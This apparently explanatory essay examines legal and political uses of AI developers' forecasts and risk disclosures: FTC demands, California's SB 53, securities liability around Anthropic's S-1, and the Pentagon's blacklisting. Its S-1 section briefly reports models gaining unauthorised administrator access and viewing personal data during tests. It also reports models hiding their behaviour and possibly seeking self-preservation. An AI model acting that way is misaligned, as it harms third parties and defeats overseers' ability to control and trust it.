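The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2026 and confirmed it about two weeks before sending its first known demands for documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker (2026) reported the investigation on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, when both companies were facing scrutiny over security incidents that had recently become public.

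On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that lets the agency gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with the investigation (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency requested documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed its S-1, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. It had also sent demands to individuals at other AI companies, an FTC spokesperson said (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

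Executives' capability forecasts and risk estimates aren't known to be among the subjects. Marketing materials are the closest subject, and they could include a forecast. The FTC could also ask executives about their public statements when they testify. The agency has not accused either company of deception, and it may not need to, because it can also act against unfair practices even if the company never said anything misleading about them. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

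If the FTC brings a deception case, it would probably focus on reassurances, because people may buy a chatbot subscription when its maker says it is safe, but few buy one because the maker has warned that AI might kill everyone. Warnings would then be useful for comparison. In October, Anthropic told investors that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and that people have got around them (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). An FTC lawyer could compare that disclosure with the company's advertisements and ask whether customers had received the same information.

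On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Florida's earlier suit alleges that OpenAI exaggerated what ChatGPT can do.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can order the company to stop and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. The order might matter more than the penalties. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could result in significant costs and change how it designs its models.

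### California's ban on false statements about catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Under the act, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about "its management of catastrophic risk" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and they may not make false statements about whether they follow it.

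The law exempts a developer's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely told reporters that a model was harmless, without asking the people who had tested it, would meet the first condition but probably not the second.

Catastrophic risk has a fairly narrow meaning here. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the developer's model must foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including expert-level help with biological and similar weapons and, as a California State Assembly analysis explains, an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Amodei's Senate testimony about biological attacks would fall within the definition. Anthropic's forecast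 of AI with a Nobel Prize winner's abilities would not, because it predicts a capability, not a harm. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would usually fall outside as well, because each suicide would be a separate incident.

The ban applies in principle to exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance. The state is much more likely to pursue false reassurance, because a developer might use it to persuade officials not to intervene. Suppose a company's tests showed that a new model could carry out a major cyberattack by itself, but the company told the public that it had found no serious risk of this. That statement would break California law even if no attack followed.

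Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which applies only to large developers and goes up to $1 million per violation, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or $1 million about every eight minutes. The sum alone is unlikely to worry a company of that size, though several false statements could bring several penalties, and the publicity would hurt more than the fine.

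California also has to discover that a statement was false. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers comply and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism is mostly right, though the law creates some useful records. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, by default every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents to that office and say whether internal use was involved, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. An investigator could compare these documents with the company's public statements from the same time.

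Employees may be the best source of evidence that a developer's public statement is misleading, because they are the most likely to know when a reassuring claim contradicts recent test results. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes it as a major success that staff can now report a large developer's false statements about its safety framework.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that companies would respond to the law by avoiding the subject of catastrophic risk. Executives can decline interviews without breaking the law, but large developers can't avoid the subject entirely, because they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

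New York will have a similar rule from 1 January 2027, when its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the state's attorney general could sue large developers for making false statements or failing to file required reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers have since amended the act to match California's more closely, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

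### What investors can sue over

A developer that misleads investors risks much larger sums. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 allows people who bought shares in a public offering to sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it omitted a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company lied or was careless. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't use that defense.

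Anthropic's registration statement took effect on 18 November 2026, and the company sold its shares for $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Section 11 damages per share can't exceed the offering price, so the maximum for the 980 million shares in the offering is about $81 billion, not counting extra shares that the banks could buy. Anthropic would owe that much only if the shares became worthless and it couldn't show that something other than the misstatement caused the loss.

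The safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies some protection from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, including revenue projections and plans for future products. A company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the result different. It is also protected if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

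The safe harbour doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. It also excludes companies that don't yet file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress left out new companies because investors have little history to check their promises against. The safe harbour therefore doesn't protect the forecasts in Anthropic's S-1, although it could cover similar forecasts on a later earnings call.

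Some AI forecasts might not qualify even then. "Our next model will double our revenue" is clearly a projection about the company, but a prediction that somebody will build superhuman AI by 2030 is about the world, so a judge could decide that it isn't a forward-looking statement. An investor would still have to show that the prediction was false or misleading.

A company making its first offering can rely on "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine that judges developed, under which specific warnings may keep an optimistic forecast from being misleading. In 1993 a federal appeals court applied it to Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus for the casino's bonds said the owners believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. It didn't, and the bondholders sued. They lost because the prospectus had also explained in detail why the casino might fail, including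 that it had no operating history and would open in a crowded market. A general warning that all investments are risky wouldn't have been enough.

These warnings protect predictions, but they don't excuse hiding something that has already happened. Saying that a problem "could" occur may itself be a false statement if the company knows it already has. In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, found that a software bug had exposed users' private data. Its next reports to investors referred to earlier warnings that such problems could occur and didn't mention the bug. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let shareholders pursue the claim that this was misleading, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

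### The risks in Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains about 69,800 words on what could go wrong. Chakravorti (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that this is about 30% of the filing. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the equivalent section of Meta's filing had 15,600 words.

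Long lists of risks are common, as the IPO scholar Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the length of Anthropic's list proves less than it seems to. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words for its list. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business problems, such as computing contracts that require payment whether or not customers appear. Anthropic also warns that the government may single it out.

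The passages about AI itself are more unusual. In the best known, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. This carefully worded statement is plainly true, since people have raised those concerns. It gives no probability and doesn't commit Anthropic to sharing the concerns.

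The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company plays down the danger "quite a lot". He has a point, particularly because Anthropic is more direct about the benefits. It writes "we believe" that abundant AI will transform every part of the economy more than electricity or the internet did, but presents catastrophe as a concern that people have raised.

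That makes it hard to accept the view of the website The State of AI that a prospectus turns talk about risk into a legal representation of what management believes. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have represented little on this point. An investor could argue that the sentence is a half-truth because Amodei has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. But that figure was already public and widely reported, so Anthropic could reply that it hadn't hidden it. The investor would also need a financial loss to sue over, and a lawsuit about human extinction would be difficult to bring in practice.

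Anthropic is more specific about autonomous harm, warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", because they don't share people's intentions or because they try to preserve themselves. According to Nolan, the company also warns that a misbehaving model could introduce weaknesses into later models, because Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and helps with its safety work. Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure whether models behave as intended, because some have become better at hiding what they are doing.

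Several of these warnings describe events that have already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and viewed somebody's personal information. The company writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and after Alphabet's experience a lawyer would insist on the words "have been". It also writes that its best models have already shown abilities that could help people develop weapons.

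The warning about insurance matters most directly to shareholders. Anthropic writes that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company would then owe whatever insurance didn't cover, and its shareholders could lose their whole investment. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance has already failed to fully cover a smaller loss, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that some of the company's promises to cover its customers' legal losses have no upper limit.

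Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November and added a capability forecast. According to Rijo, the company now states that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety precautions the company will take as its models improve.

This forecast contains facts. Anthropic used the word "may" because it was uncertain whether it would soon cross its threshold. But the company also writes that its "internal estimates" and expectations for future models support the forecast. Whether those estimates existed on 2 November is a question of fact, and investors could ask to see them in a lawsuit. The forecast is also clearly material, since the amended filing lists about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.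 Investors would want to know how quickly the company expects its technology to improve before helping to pay for those commitments.

Anthropic revised its registration statement again on 17 November, the day before it took effect. The risk section of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) starts on page 30.

### Why securities law rewards writing risks down

Companies have an especially strong incentive to list every risk in an initial public offering, because shareholders can sue under Section 11 over an omitted risk without proving fault. SEC rules also require companies to discuss the main factors that make their shares risky. The statutory safe harbour doesn't apply to an initial public offering, so the company depends on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which protects its forecasts only if the warnings are specific.

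A long list of risks might frighten buyers, and other people outside the company can read it too. Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. The S-1 is itself such a statement. A sentence that protects Anthropic from a shareholder who lost money could be a party admission in a suit by someone Claude had injured. Anthropic's lawyers evidently decided that this risk was acceptable, or that the company had already said so much in public that a little more would hardly matter.

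These incentives produce full disclosure of the risks shareholders face, which aren't always the same as the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti, who keeps a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam, found that the S-1 mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of skills among people who let AI do their work. He proposes that Anthropic file a second document on the harm its products could do to the public. Securities law doesn't require one, because a doctor's loss of skill at reading scans costs Anthropic nothing unless the doctor or a patient sues.

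### One forecast and three ways to publish it

Suppose an AI developer is preparing its first sale of shares. In an internal memo, its researchers estimate a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 its models will be able to do all of the company's AI research without human help. They add that nobody at the company yet knows how to control such models reliably. The company has to decide what to put in its S-1.

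| Choice | What the S-1 says | Claim it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | "We expect to automate AI research fully by 2028." | Shareholders allege that the company didn't believe its own forecast. |
| Candour | "We see a 30% chance of this by the end of 2028 and can't yet reliably control such models." | Injured people cite it as proof that the company knew of the danger. |
| Withholding | "AI may continue to improve quickly." | Shareholders allege a half-truth. California may sue if the company has also said that it has the danger under control. |

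The hyped version is the easiest to attack. Most readers would take "expect" to mean more likely than not, and the memo shows that the company's own experts didn't think the outcome was that likely. Warnings elsewhere in the S-1 would help only a little, because they concern what might happen later, while the sentence misstates what the company believed when it wrote it. The company's best defence would be that its executives had sincerely rejected the memo, and they would need to show why.

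Suppose the company sold 100 million shares at $40 and the price fell to $28 when a newspaper published the memo. If the buyers still owned the shares at that price when they sued, they would have lost $12 per share, or $1.2 billion in total. If the company could prove that a market-wide drop caused $5 of the fall, it would owe $700 million.

If the chief executive made the same prediction on an earnings call a year later, labelled it as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings, the statutory safe harbour would probably apply. Many courts read the 1995 law as protecting such a statement even if the speaker knew it was false. An established company can therefore exaggerate its prospects with less legal risk than a new one.

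The candid version is the safest against shareholder claims. If 2028 ends without automated research, the forecast won't have been false, because the company put the chance of that outcome at 70%. But the company would have to keep the number up to date until the registration took effect. If its researchers raised their estimate to 60% the week before that, the old 30% would become misleading. People who aren't shareholders pose a bigger danger. If one of the company's models escaped and caused damage, the victims would quote the admission about control to show conscious disregard.

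Withholding the forecast avoids that quotation for a while, but shareholders could still argue that the vague sentence was a half-truth, or that SEC rules required the company to disclose what it knew. The company would reply that a guess by some of its researchers isn't a fact that investors need, and it might win. Its position would be even stronger after the offering, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors can't sue over pure silence under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, although they can sue over half-truths.

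A victim's lawyer could still obtain the memo in discovery. If the company had assured the public that it could control its most advanced models, the memo would be strong evidence that the assurance was false, and California could seek up to $1 million for each false assurance. The shareholders in the hyped version could recover 700 times as much, so this developer would risk far more by exaggerating its progress to investors than by playing down a danger to the public.

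## How lawmakers, officials and critics quote the developers

Politicians can use developers' forecasts much more freely than lawyers can. A senator quoting Sam Altman doesn't have to satisfy the hearsay rule, and OpenAI can't insist that the senator also read out the next sentence. Politicians have used the forecasts to argue for more regulation, less regulation and a shorter working week.

Some politicians treat a forecast as expert authority. They argue that if the people building AI say it will soon do most office work, governments should prepare for that. Others treat a forecast as an admission, and argue that a company that has called its own technology dangerous can't object to being regulated. Some critics argue that developers make frightening predictions to sell products, shut out smaller rivals or distract people from present harms.

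Each argument has a different weakness. An appeal to authority is only as good as the forecast and the evidence behind it. An admission can embarrass a company even if the forecast is wrong, because critics are only asking the company to be consistent, but it works only against that company. An accusation of bad faith depends on the forecaster's motives, which outsiders can rarely prove, and a forecast made for selfish reasons may still be correct.

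### Forecasts as expert authority

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU's budget that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

When someone used the EU's rules on access to documents to request the evidence for von der Leyen's claim, the Commission cited statements by technology companies' chief executives, including Altman and Dario Amodei. In November 2025 dozens of scientists signed an open letter asking her to retract the claim, objecting that she had presented companies' marketing as if it were a scientific finding.

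The scientists were right about the evidence. The Commission could have used a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in January 2024. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Outperforming people at every task is much harder than approaching human reasoning, so the survey doesn't contradict von der Leyen. But it would have given her audience some idea of how much experts disagreed and how uncertain they were.

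The prediction has held up better than the evidence for it. By November 2026 Anthropic was telling investors that AI might be about to accelerate progress dramatically, and "approach human reasoning" is vague enough to describe many outcomes. Von der Leyen still had a duty to know why she believed the prediction. She also presented the companies' forecast as the Commission's own by saying "we expect", so listeners had no obvious reason to discount it as they might have if it had come from someone who sells AI.

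US Senator Bernie Sanders relied on a developer more openly. On 6 October 2025 his staff on the Senate committee that covers labor published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, which estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs, roughly six in every ten, within ten years. The staff quoted Amodei's May warning to Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

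The estimate of 100 million came from ChatGPT. Sanders's staff gave it descriptions of the tasks in each occupation and asked how much of the work AI could replace. The best-known quotation came from Amodei, the chief executive of another developer. The estimate and his forecast are poor checks on each other because ChatGPT was trained on many articles about AI taking jobs, including articles about his forecast.

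It may seem odd that Sanders trusts people he calls oligarchs. He could answer that executives know what their products can do and gain nothing by frightening workers. The second claim is doubtful, because warning workers that AI can do their jobs also advertises it to their employers. Amodei may be entirely sincere, but his forecast harms Anthropic less than it first appears to.

Even if a forecast is correct, people can disagree about how to respond. Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue from using AI models, while Sanders's staff recommended a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. Someone else could accept the same forecast and propose retraining or no new policy.

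Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner cited similar numbers a month later when they introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Hawley said that "experts project" AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Amodei had given the same range in the Axios interview, but Hawley's statement didn't mention him or that his company sells AI.

Their bill is nevertheless a sensible use of a doubtful forecast. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor how many jobs they had cut because of AI. This would give the government early warning if Amodei was right, and would do little harm if he was wrong. A 32-hour week is a much larger change to base on the same prediction.

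### Forecasts as admissions

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, who read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity. Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", said this was his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman to name his.

The blog post Blumenthal quoted was about machines that might wipe people out, but he asked Altman an easier question, and Altman answered by talking about employment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying at the same table, then pointed out that Altman still hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Altman replied that his worst fear was the industry causing significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

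Altman had come to ask for regulation, so the senators didn't need to extract a concession from him, as an opposing lawyer would have tried to do. He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

Two years later, at a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt what Cruz called Europe's heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". A licensing agency and a prior-approval system needn't be identical, but it is hard to see how an agency could license a model without approving it. Senators can now quote Altman's 2023 statements to support regulation or his 2025 answer to oppose it.

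Political admissions generally have limited force because Congress, unlike a jury, doesn't have to decide what an old admission is worth. A company can agree that AI needs regulation and still object to every actual bill, and its earlier warnings will cause it only some embarrassment. They put even less pressure on its rivals; Altman, for instance, wasn't speaking for Meta when he asked for licences.

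Lawmakers have had more success quoting developers' safety commitments. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their largest models for catastrophic risks. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that the bill asked companies to do what they had already promised. This is hard for a company to answer, because if it calls the tests impossible or pointless, it has to explain why it promised them.

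OpenAI still said that such rules should come from Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. But Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and required the kind of safety framework that several large developers had been publishing voluntarily.

### Accusations of bad faith

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about being both optimistic about AI and afraid of it, in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

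The theory is plausible in outline, because a company with billions of dollars can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up can't, so strict rules might protect it from competition. Altman had faced the same suspicion after the 2023 hearing, and answered that regulation should apply only above a capability threshold and leave smaller models alone.

Amodei replied similarly to Sacks on 21 October. He wrote that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them, and that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This slightly overstates the exemption, since some duties also apply to smaller frontier developers, but very few start-ups train frontier models.

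The reply is weaker against the narrower charge that Anthropic backed the law out of commercial interest. Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework, which the law requires, so complying cost it less than it cost any large competitor that had to start from scratch. The evidence is consistent with both public spirit and commercial interest, and Sacks produced no internal document that would distinguish between them.

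Critics on the political left accuse the companies of almost the opposite. One example is *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making. It begins with the cigarette executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a better method. They talk so much about future catastrophe that present problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small, and they present themselves as the only people able to control what they have made.

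His main evidence is the open letter of March 2023 in which Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training the most powerful models. He writes that none of the executives who signed it then paused. He also points out that von der Leyen repeated the 2023 extinction statement in a speech that September, praised the American companies' "voluntary rules" a few seconds later, and afterwards pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

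Some of this history is doubtful. Kayser-Bril writes that government documents from before 2023, including American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. But the White House's main AI report of October 2016 discussed superintelligent machines that might leave people "extinct at worst", and concluded that the idea should have little effect on current policy. The timing of the changes to the AI Act doesn't fit this account very well either. The Commission formally proposed to delay and relax parts of the Act in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, when there were many other reasons for doing so, including pressure from European companies.

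To test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from other AI risks, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't make them less worried about bias or misinformation. These were members of the public, though, and a legislature has less time to spare, so a committee that spends a day on extinction has less time for deepfakes.

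Kayser-Bril could have said more about the companies' lobbying. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate to require licences, *Time* reported that OpenAI had pressed EU officials to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. OpenAI could say, without contradiction, that it wanted strict rules for future superhuman systems and lighter ones for the products it was selling. But a company would also want this if Kayser-Bril were right.

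Sacks thinks developers frighten people to get regulation, and Kayser-Bril thinks they do it to avoid regulation. Both could be partly right, since a company might want one law and oppose another. But a theory of motive is very hard to disprove if it can explain both a company's support for a bill and its opposition to one. The best evidence would be private messages in which executives admitted they didn't believe their warnings. Without such messages, it helps to look at what a company does when its safety views hurt its business, as Anthropic's did in early 2026.

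### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February 2026 Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" go further.

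The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

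A company that talked about safety purely for profit would probably have signed the contract. Anthropic's refusal is therefore some evidence that it means what it says, at least about weapons and surveillance. The refusal doesn't show that Amodei believes his estimate of catastrophe, which was not at issue. Hegseth also fit the refusal into the bad-faith theory by calling it "corporate virtue-signaling".

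Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that the department had used a law against sabotage to punish it for its public statements and its negotiating position. The parallel case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

The government could have made an obvious argument against Anthropic by quoting its leaders. They had warned for years that AI is hard to understand and might escape control, and Clark had said explicitly that it isn't predictable. The department could have asked why any army would want such a technology.

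The department quoted Anthropic mainly to show that the company was hostile. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, examines in detail the four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons. Michael cited public statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as grounds for distrust, and complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department also added to the official record an 88-page copy of an essay on AI risk that Amodei had published in January. Lin discusses the essay's call for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

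The government's lawyer, James Harlow, defended this use of speech at a hearing on 30 July. According to the live notes in Parloff (2026), *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Harlow argued that a company's statements can be evidence of its intent. He also said that the department had known about Anthropic's earlier statements on safety, and that this "favors us", because it had kept working with the company anyway. On this argument, the continued work showed that the department hadn't minded Anthropic's years of warnings about AI.

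Unpredictability did come up in the Washington case, at the argument on 19 May. Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer to set aside the insults and the fear of a kill switch, because the department was still concerned that the model "is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Neither report connects these remarks to anything Anthropic had said. Both judges were describing the department's worry, and, as Axios noted, the problem isn't unique to Claude. The government later conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's black box.

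In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, who wrote the opinion, used Anthropic's own words against it. "As Anthropic admits", he wrote, the company builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from doing things Anthropic wants to prevent. He quoted the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, on the principles that Claude learns to follow, and Amodei on training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

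These statements describe how Anthropic trains an existing product. They contain no capability forecast or risk estimate, and the court's summary of its reasons doesn't rely on one. Anthropic meant them to be reassuring, since a model with good values should be harder to misuse. The military took them to mean that a supplier able to give a model values might give it some that would interfere with a mission. The court added that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

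The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the strongest version of the government's case, which is that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Anthropic replied that it can't reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests every new model first. Its lawyer also told Lin that a real saboteur would have promised the department anything it wanted instead of picking a public fight about safety.

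### Two courts on punishment for speech

Lin had ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, a month before the appeals court decided the other case. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing even without that speech.

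Lin found that it hadn't proved this. Anthropic's two restrictions had applied for two years while the government praised Claude and gave the company a security clearance. Nobody had called the company a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, and that the law did not allow penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views".

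The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the cause, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The two courts also applied different statutes. The one before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, in addition to the department's own purchasing decision.

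Those differences explain some of the disagreement, but Lin has the better evidence about motive. A department worried only about a contract term would have had no reason to write a memo about the company's behavior in the press. The appeals court's view is easier to defend on whether the refusal alone could have justified dropping a supplier, and Lin agreed that the department was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

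On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Since 2018, the court has reversed several of its own panels that sided with the executive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to rehear this case.

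Lin's ruling would not stop officials from quoting developers. A senator can read Amodei's forecasts aloud, and a regulator can cite them as evidence that Anthropic knew about a danger. Lin reads the First Amendment as forbidding the government from punishing a company because it spoke. That motive is clear enough when the Secretary of War announces his reasons on social media, but it would be much harder to identify if an agency quietly opened an investigation and gave a neutral reason for it.

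In its S-1, Anthropic warns investors that "statements by our executives" have attracted criticism from influential political figures and may continue to do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It says the consequences could include investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for its staff. The filing doesn't name Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September.

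The warning doesn't prove that an executive's remarks prompted any particular investigation. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, for instance, followed security incidents that would have interested a regulator even if Amodei had said nothing. But when Anthropic warned about losing contracts, it had already lost some. It told investors that it still expected to keep speaking publicly about AI policy.

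## Why legal exposure might silence forecasts, and what other industries show

Anthropic expects to keep speaking publicly about AI despite the legal and political risks, but another company could decide to say less. Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" for cases where people withhold lawful and useful speech because they fear legal consequences. This could lead AI developers to under-report, which means publicly stating weaker expectations of progress or danger than their own staff hold.

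It is hard to tell whether legal exposure silences forecasts, since a company that keeps quiet rarely explains why. But other companies faced lawsuits over their predictions before AI developers did. Shareholders have sued over profit forecasts for decades, and plaintiffs have examined the internal research of oil and social media companies.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for expecting a chilling effect has four premises:

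1. Publishing a forecast adds to a company's expected liability.
2. The company knows this.
3. It responds by saying less, not by taking more care.
4. No other incentive outweighs the legal one.

Public forecasts usually do add to a developer's liability, but the increase may be small. Sam Altman's remarks about extinction prove little in a suit over a chatbot, and OpenAI's warnings about errors helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit. A precise forecast about a particular product adds more liability, but it is also the kind that would be most useful to the public.

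Anthropic has told investors that its statements could be used against it in court, so the second premise is hard to doubt. The third is more questionable, because liability is partly meant to make companies careful. A developer worried that its forecast of AI-assisted cyberattacks would be used against it in court could delay the model until it had better safeguards. But a delay might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would be much cheaper to delete the forecast from a blog post.

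Developers have good reasons to make predictions. They want to raise money, recruit researchers and influence governments, and some executives believe they have a duty to warn people. Most of these are reasons to forecast capabilities rather than estimate risks. Lawyers would probably find it easier to talk an executive out of stating a probability of disaster, which brings in little money, than out of making an exciting forecast that helps to sell shares.

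### When hiding a forecast is cheaper

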